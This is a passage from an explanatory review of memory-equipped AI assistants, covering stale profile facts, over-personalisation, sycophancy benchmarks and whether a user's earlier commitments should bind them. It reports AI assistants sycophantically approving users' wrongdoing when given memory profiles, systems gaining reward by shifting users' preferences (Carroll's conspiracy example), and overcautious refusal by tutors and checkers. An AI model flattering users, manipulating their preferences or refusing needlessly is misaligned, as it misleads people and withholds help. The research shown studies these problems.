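For Gemini, the instruction prevented about 19 mistakes with unsuitable preferences for every one it caused with suitable preferences, given equal numbers of each. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the instruction is worth using unless suitable preferences are more than about 19 times as common as unsuitable ones.

A general call for caution can do much more harm. When Xiang and colleagues reminded DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate, its accuracy on conflicts with evidence rose by 32 points with the full history and by 10 with a memory system called A-Mem. But its accuracy on requests that called for personalisation fell by 13 to 21 points. The instruction in BenchPreS may have done less harm because it covered both using suitable preferences and leaving out unsuitable ones. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy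 by 10 to 28 points.

Other remedies change which memories reach the model. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of filtering or condensing them. The most effective improved scores for avoiding over-personalisation by up to 20%, but some of these methods lowered scores on a separate test of personal memory by as much as 8.5%. Methods that kept memory scores stable improved the over-personalisation scores by at most 6.7%.

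In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept every memory and grouped them under headings such as health, work and family. A language model sorted the memories and could add new headings. The table shows average failure rates on PersistBench for seven models, alongside results for a search that returned only memories above a set similarity to the question.

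| How the model received the memories | Leakage between areas of life | Failure to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|
| One plain list | 56% | 23% |
| Grouped under headings | 47% | 21% |
| Only those similar to the question | 24% | 71% |

Grouping reduced leakage without any loss of useful personalisation, which fits the idea that models handle a preference better when its topic is clear. The strict search prevented far more leakage, gaining 32 points on that measure, but it lost 48 points on useful personalisation, which made the memory nearly useless. It would therefore be worthwhile only if questions at risk of leakage were at least one and a half times as common as questions that needed a memory. The benchmarks do not show how common either kind is in everyday use.

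Headings did almost nothing about agreement with stored beliefs, where the failure rate stayed at about 95%. MemAdapter is aimed at this problem and works in three steps:

1. For each memory, the model imagines several tasks in which the memory might come up, and notes what it could and could not justify in each.
2. It compares these notes with the actual request and writes an instruction for each memory. A user's profession might affect the vocabulary of an answer, for example, but not its conclusion.
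3. It writes the answer and checks that every use of a memory stays within its instruction.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and five memory systems, MemAdapter reduced sycophancy failures on PersistBench from 77–82% to 51–59%. Leakage fell by 3 to 11 points with four of the systems and rose slightly with the fifth. Failures to use helpful memories also rose with the fifth system, from 3% to 9%.

GPT-5.6-sol's overall score on MemSyco-Bench rose by 3 to 40 points across the five memory systems, with the largest gains for the systems that had performed worst. On requests that called for personalisation, however, its accuracy fell by 4 to 9 points with three systems and rose by 1 to 3 with the other two. MemAdapter and MemSyco-Bench share several authors, so MemAdapter's results on PersistBench, which another team designed, are the more independent evidence.

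MemAdapter requires three calls to the model for each answer. Three rounds of ordinary reflection achieved less, so the gains don't come only from extra computation. But a plain instruction against sycophancy was nearly as good at judging when to use memories. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash received memories from a simple search, the instruction raised its accuracy on this task from 74% to 90%, and MemAdapter raised it to 91%. On PersistBench's questions about stored beliefs, the failure rate was 70% with the instruction and 54% with MemAdapter, so the extra calls are easier to justify for a question about medical treatment than for a dinner recipe.

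## Whether assistants notice changes that the user never announces

A profile can go out of date without the user openly contradicting anything in it. For example, a user might tell an assistant that they cycle to work every day and ask about gear. Months later, they mention that they broke a leg playing basketball and ask how to recover, but say nothing about cycling. When they next ask for help planning their commute, the assistant should not suggest cycling, even though the request is ordinary and the user hasn't corrected the stored habit.

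The example comes from *STALE*, a benchmark that Chao, Bai and colleagues published in May 2026. *STALE* defines an implicit conflict as one where the user's new statement rules out an old one, given ordinary knowledge of the world, and the user has said nothing since the old statement that openly corrects it, such as "I no longer cycle".

### How STALE works

STALE has 400 scenarios of two kinds. In half of them, the old and new statements concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new flat in Portland. The other half are knock-on conflicts, in which a change in one part of the user's life undermines a fact about another. The broken leg is one of these, because the user reports a change in their health and the assistant has to work out what it means for their commute.

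Each scenario contains 50 dated conversations, totalling about 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). One conversation contains the old statement, a later one contains the new statement, and the other 48 cover unrelated matters. Language models wrote the statements, and the researchers checked and edited them. Each scenario comes with three questions.

| Question | Example | What counts as a pass |
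|---|---|---|
| Direct | Does the user still cycle to the office? | Recognising that the old fact may no longer hold |
| Loaded | Since the user enjoys cycling to work, can you recommend a new scenic route? | Challenging the assumption or mentioning the new situation |
| Everyday | What's the best way for me to get to a meeting at the office tomorrow? | A plan that suits someone with a broken leg |

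The loaded question refers to "the user" in the third person, as if a stranger were asking. If the user asked for a cycling route themselves, the request would be evidence that their leg had healed, and an assistant that refused would be trusting its record over someone who knows better. But the pass mark is lenient enough that an assistant would probably pass if it gave the route and mentioned the leg.

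A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 96% of a sample of 240. On everyday requests, it never passed an answer that people had failed, but it failed 7 of the 42 that people had passed, so the scores for those requests are probably a little too low.

### Knowing about a change and acting on it

The best model Chao and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. The project's code page, icedreamc's *STALE and CUP-Mem*, has since added Claude Opus 4.6. Each cell in the table gives the score for same-fact conflicts, then the score for knock-on conflicts.

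| Model | Direct | Loaded | Everyday | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5% / 21% | 10% / 9% | 42.5% / 36.5% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |

When the two statements concerned the same fact, Gemini recognised 92% of outdated facts if asked about them directly, but avoided relying on the old fact in only 30% of the questions that assumed it was still true. So it could often recognise that a user had left Seattle, yet still recommend a Seattle neighbourhood when a question assumed they lived there. Nearly every model did worse on nearly every kind of question when a change in one fact made a different fact outdated.

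All of these models date from March 2026 or earlier. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) later tested Claude Sonnet 5 on the 400 scenarios, and it scored 39.5%. This figure isn't comparable with those in the table, because Sonnet had to work from short extracts instead of the full history, and the extracts contained both the old and the new evidence in only 58% of scenarios. Like the earlier models, Sonnet did worst on loaded questions, handling only 17% correctly, compared with 56% of everyday requests.

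*MEME*, by Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, reports even worse results when a change to one fact affects others. Six memory systems averaged 2.9% on updating the dependent facts and 1.4% on recognising that an earlier answer had become uncertain. Most stronger language models did not close the gap. An agent that used Claude Opus 4.7 and kept its memory in files partly closed it, at about 70 times the cost of the basic set-up.

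### Where the failure occurs

An assistant with a memory could fail because it never finds the user's new statement, or because it finds the statement but doesn't use it. Chao and colleagues investigated this with LightMem, which did best of the five existing memory systems they tested (17.8% overall, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers).

| | Direct | Loaded | Everyday |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightMem retrieved the new evidence | 77.5% | 77.5% | 67.8% |
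| The old evidence ranked first | 88.2% | 84.5% | 25.5% |
| The answer was wrong even with the new evidence | 56.1% | 99.0% | 78.6% |

Better retrieval would not have helped LightMem much. It answered 37% of the direct questions correctly. If it had found the new evidence every time, and answered as accurately as it did when it actually found it, its score would have risen only to 44%. By the same calculation, its score on everyday requests would have risen from 15.5% to 21%.

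A better moment to catch the conflict is when the new statement arrives. LightMem then recalls the three stored entries that seem most closely related, and in 60.5% of cases these included the outdated entry. But it marked only 3.3% of those outdated entries for revision, so it revised the right entry in about 2% of all cases. When it didn't, the old and new statements both stayed in memory, with nothing to show which was current.

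One example follows a user who moved from Seattle to Austin. When asked directly, the assistant answered that the user had moved to Austin. But when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it began by offering some. The search had ranked the old Seattle entry first and the best entry about Austin tenth, presumably because the question mentioned Seattle.

Chao and colleagues also examined two Qwen models that read the whole history without a memory system. The models' attention linked the question to both the old and the new conversation, but hardly linked the new conversation to the old one. The models therefore seem to have left the conflict unresolved until somebody asked a question, and the wording of that question could then influence the answer. This is only a correlation from a small sample, but it fits the poor scores on loaded questions.

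### Revising old entries when new evidence arrives

Chao and colleagues propose a remedy called CUPMem, which is designed to resolve the conflict as soon as the new statement comes in. It files facts under ten areas of life, such as health, work and transport. In the broken-leg example, it would work roughly as follows.

1. **Extract the change.** CUPMem picks out the injury from the conversation, ignores the small talk around it, and files it under health.
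2. **Search for entries that may depend on it.** It looks at the other health entries, then at areas that an injury is likely to affect, such as transport. It also runs a limited search over everything else. The cycling entry turns up even though it has no words in common with the new statement.
3. **Judge each old entry.** A language model decides whether to keep the entry, replace it, archive it as outdated or treat it as unresolved.
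4. **Block what is unsettled.** The user probably can't cycle, but might be taking the bus or working from home. CUPMem marks the current way of commuting as unknown, so that the bike doesn't remain the default just because nothing has replaced it.
5. **Answer from what is left.** When a question arrives, CUPMem checks what it takes for granted against the current entries. It can use archived entries only as history.

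The table compares CUPMem with its underlying language model run alone and with the best model in the original test. Each score is an average over the two kinds of conflict.

| System | Direct | Loaded | Everyday | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 20% | 0% | 6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 80.5% | 22% | 63% | 55.2% |

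The gain on loaded questions is very large, but CUPMem did much worse than Gemini without any help on everyday requests, which are most of what users ask.

Some of this weakness probably comes from using GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly limited model. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran CUPMem with Qwen3.5-122B on 60 of the knock-on conflicts, adapted so that an agent returns to a shared task after its teammates have changed things. CUPMem passed 75% of the everyday requests, compared with 43% on knock-on conflicts in the original test. It also used about nine times as many tokens as the simplest systems in the comparison. In the original test, it cost 37 cents per scenario, compared with 2 cents for LightMem. Spread over 50 conversations, that is less than a cent each, which seems reasonable for an assistant that people rely on every day.

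The fixed list of areas is a more serious limit, because any such list will leave out some kinds of fact, although Chao and colleagues drew it up without looking at the test scenarios. They describe CUPMem as a prototype. They designed both the test and the remedy, so the results from Xiong and colleagues are useful as outside confirmation.

### Checking the answer before the user sees it

Sun and He take the opposite approach and inspect the assistant's draft. The obvious method is to list everything the draft assumes about the user and compare each assumption with the record. This works when the draft mentions the outdated fact. GPT-5.5, used as a checker, caught the outdated assumption in 88% of drafts answering direct questions and all of those answering loaded ones, but in only 38% of those answering everyday requests. A list of weekend ideas may include only places near Seattle without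 stating that the user lives there, so the checker has no claim to test.

Their tool, StateAuditor, therefore also starts from the record, listing the facts about the user that have changed and checking whether the draft fits the current value of each. If the user now lives in Austin, a draft that suggests weekend trips around Seattle doesn't fit, even if it never mentions where the user lives. Before the tool can rewrite a draft because of a newly proposed change, it must quote both the old and the new statement from the record and confirm that the new one came later.

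With StateAuditor, Claude Sonnet 5's overall score rose from 39.5% to 73.6%. It handled 78% of everyday requests correctly, up from 56%, and 71% of loaded questions, up from 17%. An earlier version of the tool scored 68.6%. That score rose only to 69.2% when the earlier version had the same extra evidence and number of model calls as the newer one, but not its search for changes, so most of the further improvement came from that search.

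The method gave no significant gain on 120 harder scenarios that a Claude model had written. It also adds about five seconds to a typical answer, which would be tolerable for a travel plan but irritating in a quick exchange.

### Recognising that two statements describe the same fact

Each of these remedies has to match a new statement with the old one it affects. *StaleBench* (2026) points out that overwriting outdated facts works only if the system can tell that two statements are about the same thing. This is difficult even when the user announces the change.

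*Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) examined the memories that a system adds to the prompt before the model writes. In its tests, invented users sent messages with details such as a new time for a meeting with a colleague, then began a sentence for the assistant to complete. When the memory kept every version of a fact, 70.3% of the 1,200 prompts contained an outdated value, usually next to the current one. No prompt contained an outdated value when the memory correctly labelled each message with the person and detail it concerned and kept only the latest value under each label.

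The 70.3% figure is higher than it would be in ordinary use, because Deng and Sinchaisri deliberately revised 80% of the facts. Models also don't always repeat an outdated value from the prompt in their answers. In a smaller test with 154 prompts that contained an outdated value, one small model repeated it 45 times and an even smaller one 67 times.

Real messages do not come with labels, so a system has to assign them. Deng and Sinchaisri compared a simple rule with four language models at this task, using messages that another model had reworded.

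| | Simple rule | Four language models |
|---|---|---|
| Messages given the right label | 81% | 98% to almost 100% |
| Messages filed under the wrong detail | 0 | 13 to 93 |
| Prompts with the current value and no wrong ones | 78% | 56% to 64% |

The models labelled far more messages correctly than the rule did, but they produced worse prompts. When the rule failed to label a message, the old and new values both stayed in the memory, and the assistant could still choose the right one. But when a model filed a message under the wrong detail, the memory overwrote a fact that was still true. Three of the four models most often confused rooms with meetings, so a message about a colleague's new room could delete the current time of their meeting, and nothing in the prompt would show that it was missing.

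Matching was much harder in open conversation, where nobody had listed the possible details in advance. On 32 questions about updated facts, no method gave the two relevant statements the same label more than twice (6%). The models that assigned the labels were small, and a larger one might do better. But these users had stated the new fact plainly, while linking a broken leg to a bike takes an extra step of reasoning.

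### What happens over longer histories

STALE tests one change at a time, but a person's circumstances may change repeatedly over the years. *FINPERMA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed 276 invented investors through five to eight events each, such as a market crash or a rise in interest rates. The investors revealed changes in their attitudes only through their trades, questions and worries. Some of the questions came immediately after a severe event, when an adviser relying on the old profile would be most likely to make a mistake.

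When Qwen3.7-Max could read an investor's whole history, its accuracy fell only slightly, from 53.4% during ordinary events to 51.9% after a shock. With a memory system called Mem0, which stores extracted facts instead of full conversations, accuracy fell from 45.4% to 38.9%. The gap widened from 8 points to 13.

Such summaries can lose signs that a user's preferences have changed. A second memory system, MemOS, matched the full history on plain facts about the investor (about 27% each), but scored 32% on questions about changing preferences, compared with 53% for the full history. A summary might record that an investor owns a technology fund but omit the nervous remark about it that showed they had lost their appetite for risk.

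The investors' reactions came from fixed rules, including a formula that made anxious investors react more strongly. The results therefore show whether assistants can detect rule-generated changes, which may be tidier than those real investors go through. The study also ran each memory system only once.

VitaBench 2.0 tests assistants on everyday errands, such as ordering food and booking travel, for users whose tastes change. Chen and colleagues gave 56 invented users more than 2,000 preferences, then added, removed or altered some between tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 50% of tasks when given the full history, 45% when it managed its own memory and 43% when it searched a store of past records.

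Average scores generally declined over each user's first ten tasks. This decline can't be clearly attributed to changing preferences, because the history also grew longer with every task and Chen and colleagues did not report separate scores for preferences that had changed. Agents struggled even when they received a user's true preferences, so overlooking changes can't be the only problem.

### Divorces and bereavements

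Google acknowledged the problem when it connected Gemini to users' email and photos in January 2026. Woodward, who gave the golf photos example, also warned that Gemini might struggle with relationship changes such as divorce. The accompanying paper, *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), adds that the model won't always know about a divorce or a death in the family, and might suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner. The model might also recommend the sequel to a book that the user bought and returned the next day. It may even recommend another steakhouse a week after the user has said that they don't usually eat steak.

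Neither document gives figures for how often this happens. The examples do show why the problem is harder for an assistant that reads email than it is in STALE, where a later message always contains the clue. When a couple separates, there may be no such message. The only evidence may be that they have stopped making joint bookings, which people do for many reasons.

An outdated entry can also get worse over time. If a system treated a pregnancy mentioned in spring the way ChatGPT's memory treats a planned trip, it would assume by winter that the baby had been born. A user who had lost the pregnancy and never told the assistant could then get a cheerful suggestion about the child's first Christmas.

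Benchmarks count such a mistake the same as any other wrong answer, but it would hurt far more than a suggestion to cycle with a broken leg, so an assistant should need less evidence before it holds back. Suppose a married user loses 1 unit of convenience if the assistant doesn't suggest an anniversary dinner, and the suggestion does 50 units of harm to a recently divorced user. By the formula used for the drowsiness warning, the assistant should hold back whenever the chance of a divorce is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. A few months without joint bookings might be enough to raise the chance above that.

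An assistant can hold back without changing the profile. If there is a 2% chance that the user has divorced, deleting the marriage from the record would nearly always be wrong, and asking "Are you still married?" would be offensive. The assistant can instead stop bringing up the anniversary, but still help if the user mentions it. If the user wants a restaurant for that evening, it can ask how many people the table is for.

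### When the old fact still holds

Critics of eager revision can point out that most stored facts are still true, and that an assistant that doubts them all is also useless. STALE can't detect this failure, because the old fact is out of date in all 400 of its scenarios. An assistant that answered every direct question with "that may have changed" would get full marks on them.

Xiong and colleagues tested an extreme version. In a task where an agent rejoins its team, one of their comparison methods wiped the agent's memory on its return. The agent then rejected 100% of the outdated information but kept none of the information that was still valid. Yet with two of the three language models, this method had the highest score for final answers, about 96%. Measuring only final answers can therefore miss the loss of everything the agent had remembered.

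Sun and He measured false alarms with 277 test items, most of which contained no real change. The earlier version of StateAuditor detected 97.5% of real changes but marked 5% to 58% of valid facts as outdated, depending on the kind of case. The newer version kept false alarms to 5% or less and detected 87.5% of real changes.

How good that is depends on how many facts have lapsed. If one in 20 had lapsed and each version raised false alarms at its highest rate, the earlier version would be right about 8% of the time when it declared a fact out of date, compared with 48% for the newer one. The requirement to quote both statements wouldn't prevent these false alarms. When Sun and He tested this requirement on 290 pairs of genuine statements in which the later one did not replace the earlier one, all of them passed.

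The newer version also tended to add a question to its answers to confirm facts that nobody had reason to doubt. It rewrote 80% of the answers in conversations with no conflict. Sun and He then switched off the confirming questions and let it rewrite an answer only when it had found a change. With this setting, it rewrote 3% of the answers, and its score on STALE fell only from 73.6% to 72.3%. They recommend the setting wherever needless questions would be a nuisance, which surely includes most everyday use.

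Even a correct update can become outdated once the user's leg heals. Chao and colleagues set each question at a time when the new situation still applied, so STALE never tests whether an assistant resumes suggesting cycling after the user recovers. For many users, the injury will interrupt cycling only temporarily. CUPMem archives the cycling entry instead of deleting it, so the entry can be restored. An assistant could also store the injury with a rough end date. If the user asks four months later how to get to work, it can suggest the bus and ask whether they are cycling again.

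## Whether present choices or long-standing habits better express what a person wants

Even an assistant that could always tell a passing exception from a lasting change would sometimes struggle to work out what a user wants, because a person's impulses, habits and considered aims can conflict. Consider three cases:

- A student wants to learn programming and has told the assistant to give only hints. An hour before a deadline, the student asks for the finished code.
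- A user who has bet on football for years asks the assistant to help them stop, and to refuse if they ever ask for betting tips. Three weeks later, they ask for tips on tonight's match.
- A user who has watched comedy clips every evening for years decides to learn carpentry instead, and searches for a lesson.

The student and the gambler are probably acting on impulse, and their earlier instructions express their considered aims. The would-be carpenter's profile is full of comedy, and it is the departure that expresses the aim. A rule that always favoured the present, or always favoured the past, would get at least one of these cases wrong. Detecting departures perfectly wouldn't help much either, because an assistant that knew the gambler's request was a one-off would still have to decide whether to give the tips.

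### Two processes behind one record

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host. A guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips, and the host wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping somebody will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

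In their model, two processes control what a user does. One is impulsive and reacts only to the current item, such as a video. If the video appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next. If not, a deliberate process decides whether to stay, taking into account the risk of getting hooked later. The deliberate process also decides whether to open the app at all. Four quantities determine the result:

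- v is the average value of a video to the deliberate process.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each video, that the deliberate process still wants more.
- p is the chance that a video triggers the impulsive process, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

The user first watches an average of 1 / (1 − q) videos that they want to watch, then another p / (1 − p) that they don't. Each unwanted video wastes W, so:

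videos watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away. The table shows what happens as videos become more moreish, with v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

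Viewing rises while the benefit falls, until the user abruptly quits. But a longer visit can also mean the user benefits more. If p stayed at 0 and q rose to 0.89, the user would again watch about nine videos, with a benefit of 18 instead of 6. A platform that measured only visit length could not tell these cases apart, even if its sole aim were its users' welfare.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial content for only two reasons. The engaging content may be more moreish, or it may hold the user's interest for longer but give less value per item, like a long series of lessons that one short video could have replaced. When no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit.

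Other evidence can help distinguish people who are still interested from people who are merely hooked. If a platform inserts a break, interested people will mostly carry on, while hooked people get a chance to leave. Longer visits from a shrinking number of visitors are also a sign that people are hooked. A platform can also ask people how satisfied they were and check whether satisfaction falls after the longest visits.

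A profile built from clicks mixes the two processes. At a moreishness of 0.9, the user no longer wanted to watch nine of every 14 videos in the record. One search for a lesson may therefore be better evidence of the would-be carpenter's aims than hundreds of comedy clips. History may still predict the next click better, but the user may not be glad to have watched what they click on.

Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *SwitchTube*, surveyed 606 YouTube users in the United States and found that about half were trying to change how they used YouTube or planned to within a month. About half of the goals were to change the kind of video they watched, such as less comedy and more education, and about a third were to watch less.

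Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the deliberate process reflects what a person really wants. That isn't always a safe assumption. Someone with an eating disorder might calmly ask an assistant to refuse them recipes for filling meals, when their impulse to eat would be the healthier guide.

### Students who want to learn and ask for the answer

The student's case is common enough that researchers have studied it. *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* (Padiyath, Shen and Ericson, 2026) describes a programming course in which 211 of the 217 students wrote their own rules for using AI, and nobody enforced them. A student might promise to work on a problem for half an hour before asking for help.

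Of the 185 students who completed the final reflection, 58% said the exercise had changed their thinking about AI. But 13% had forgotten their rules between check-ins, and 11% had valued their rules but abandoned them under pressure, for example when an assignment was due. Students reported this to their own instructors, so the true shares could be higher. Some students asked for tools that would hold them to their intentions, such as one that asked questions before giving the code.

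The computing students in *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) also resolved to avoid AI but returned to it near deadlines. They described returning to it as a loss of control rather than something they enjoyed, and this closely resembles the impulsive process in the model.

Getting the answer can defeat a student's purpose. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites an experiment in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 harmed high-school students' performance once they no longer had it. A version that gave hints largely avoided this harm.

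Still, an assistant shouldn't assume that every student who asks for the answer is having a lapse. One student in the programming course preferred getting the points to understanding the material, because they wanted a degree and a well-paid job. For that student, the request for finished code reflects a considered aim. In the first case, holding back the code is justified by the student's own instruction, not by a general belief about what students ought to want.

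Refusing also achieves little when another chatbot will give the answer. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes a tutor, built by the instructor who wrote the paper, that asked questions instead of giving answers. It worked very well for students who were willing to engage, but it was useless for those who wanted the answer, because they could easily switch to an ordinary chatbot. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) therefore treats refusing too often as a fault to be measured and corrected. A teacher interviewed for *Relying on LLMs* (2026) suggested a compromise in which the assistant promises the solution at the start but guides the student through the problem before giving it.

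### Should an earlier request bind the user?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example much like the gambler's. Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

The argument for refusing is that Alice foresaw this moment and gave her instruction because of it. If she can cancel the instruction just by asking for a burger, it has no effect, and she can no longer get help resisting her own impulses. Respecting her autonomy includes respecting her decision to give the instruction.

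But the Alice who is asking now will live with the result. She may have learned something since, or found that the diet made her miserable. An assistant that always enforced old instructions would give a person's past self permanent control over their later one, even if they gave those instructions while frightened, badly informed or under pressure from somebody else.

Which argument is stronger depends partly on why the person wanted the commitment. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) distinguishes temptation from uncertainty. People who know they will face temptation value ways to commit themselves in advance, while people who expect to learn something new value the freedom to adapt. The gambler knew three weeks ago that there would be more football matches, so tonight's match is not new information. Alice does have new information if her doctor has since told her that an occasional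 burger is harmless.

Commitments usually vary in how strictly they bind people. Earlier research reviewed by Lukoff and colleagues found that stricter tools generally reduce screen time more, but that people get frustrated with very strict ones and abandon them. Lukoff and colleagues used their own app, SwitchTube, to test a commitment that users can easily revoke. The app shows YouTube videos in an Explore mode, which opens with recommendations, and a Focus mode, which opens with a search box. In the study, 46 people spent one week with each of three versions, one with only Explore, one with only Focus, and one that let them switch.

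The switching version gave people a greater sense of control and generally offered the best combination of satisfaction and progress towards their goals. Many liked to start with a search and explore from there. The commitment still had value even though people could give in, but the participants already wanted to change, and a week is a short test. A switch that works for comedy clips would be too weak for somebody who could lose a month's rent in an evening.

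### Telling a change of mind from a lapse

The best evidence of what a person wants is whether the new wish lasts once the temptation has passed. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that half of all requests to cancel a commitment reflect a change of mind and the other half are lapses. After a day's wait, 90% of people who have changed their minds still want to cancel, compared with 20% of those having a lapse. The chance that a request reflects a change of mind is then 82% if the person still wants to cancel after the wait, and 11% if they don't.

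A day's delay suits the gambler well, because tonight's match will be over. It doesn't suit a student whose assignment is due in an hour, so the assistant needs other evidence too:

- **New information.** A doctor's advice or a change of course is a reason the user didn't have before. A fluent argument is weaker evidence, because people can argue well for things they will regret.
- **The moment of the request.** Cancelling a betting ban on a quiet Sunday morning is more convincing than cancelling it ten minutes before kick-off.
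- **What happened last time.** If the user has cancelled the ban five times and restored it each morning, the sixth request is probably another lapse.
- **Terms set in advance.** When the user first asked for the ban, the assistant could have asked whether they wanted to be able to lift it immediately, after a day, or only after talking to their sister.

Terms the user sets in advance are especially useful because the assistant doesn't have to judge the user's state of mind. They also show whether the user was worried about temptation or wanted to keep their options open. Without them, the assistant can ask whether the exception is deliberate, as OpenAI suggests for the impulsive lava cake.

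A user's later approval of a choice is hard to interpret as further evidence of what they want if the assistant helped to produce that approval.

### When the profile helps to produce what it predicts

Suppose the would-be carpenter, tired after work, opens a video app and finds a page of comedy. They click on a clip, the click strengthens the profile, and the next evening's page has more comedy. After a month they give up on carpentry. The profile predicted this, but the prediction came true partly because the app acted on it.

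Carroll and colleagues study a more general version of this problem. In their model, how a person scores each outcome depends on their state of mind, which the AI's actions can change, whereas standard models of decision-making keep the scores fixed. One invented user, Bob, dislikes conspiracy theories and scores the first one he is shown at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he scores each further one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, converting him produces a positive total by the third step.

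Letting Bob's original preferences decide would prevent this. But if he already believed in conspiracy theories when the system first learned what he wanted, the same rule would make it keep showing them to him and try to win him back if he lost interest. The table shows four of the eight possible objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

| Whose judgement counts | Why it is attractive | How it can go wrong |
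|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | They are the one living through it | The system gains by making them easier to please |
| The person's at the start | Later changes of mind earn the system nothing | It can lock in old preferences |
| The person's at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Any manipulation that ends in approval counts as success |
| Every version the person could become | All of them must prefer the system's actions to its doing nothing | Often the system may do nothing at all |

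All eight definitions of alignment either reward influence that people may not want or are too cautious to be useful. The mathematics can't determine which version of a person is right, because the same numbers can also describe influence that seems desirable. Few people would object, for example, if Bob were learning to enjoy exercise. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

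These are toy examples, so they show what a system could gain from influencing people, not how often real systems do so. In the would-be carpenter's case, an app could test its effect by hiding comedy recommendations from a random half of the users who say they want to change. If the users without these recommendations rarely searched for comedy, the recommendations had been sustaining the habit.

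### The MIT study of profiles and agreement

An assistant can also reinforce a user's behaviour by approving of it. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues at MIT and Penn State tested whether an assistant is more likely to approve when it knows the user. They had 38 students at American colleges replace their usual chatbot with one based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks. Students sent an average of 90 messages each.

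Jain and colleagues then took ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum had decided that the poster had. Five language models answered each question with no context, with unrelated artificial conversations, with a student's real conversations, or with a short memory profile that a model had written from the student's conversations. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o graded the answers and agreed with the majority of three human graders 81.5% of the time.

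The first column of figures shows how often answers were sycophantic without context. The others show the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | No context | With real conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

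For three of the five models, a condensed profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction may have mattered more than the information. Artificial conversations, which contained nothing about the user, also raised agreement by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, MIT's February 2026 report on the study, Zewe mentions Jain's suggestion that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

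In a second test, two of the models explained policies on ten political topics. Giving them the student's conversations made no significant difference by itself. But when a model had a very accurate idea of the student's politics, its explanations matched those politics a quarter to half a point more closely on a four-point scale.

Later work supports the main finding but suggests a smaller effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the effect depended on the profile's content. A long stretch of maths and science questions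 slightly reduced agreement, which is evidence against the length of the preceding text as a general explanation.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) also found more sycophancy with memory systems than with plain chat history, and traced much of the increase to the step that extracts memories. But *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that, on questions from the same Reddit forum, personalised answers were more sympathetic and hedged more without changing whom they held responsible.

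Although a profile is meant to represent the user's longer history, in these tests it often made models more willing to approve of what the user had just said or done. A student who writes "It's fine to skip the exercise this once, isn't it?" might therefore get more encouragement from an assistant that has their profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that, without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from those who seemed open to it. A user defending a lapse may well sound closed to disagreement, and so may be more likely to get inappropriate agreement.

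Neither study shows that such approval changes what people do. Jain and colleagues didn't follow the students afterwards, and the conflicts in the test weren't the students' own.

### What each of the four views can accept

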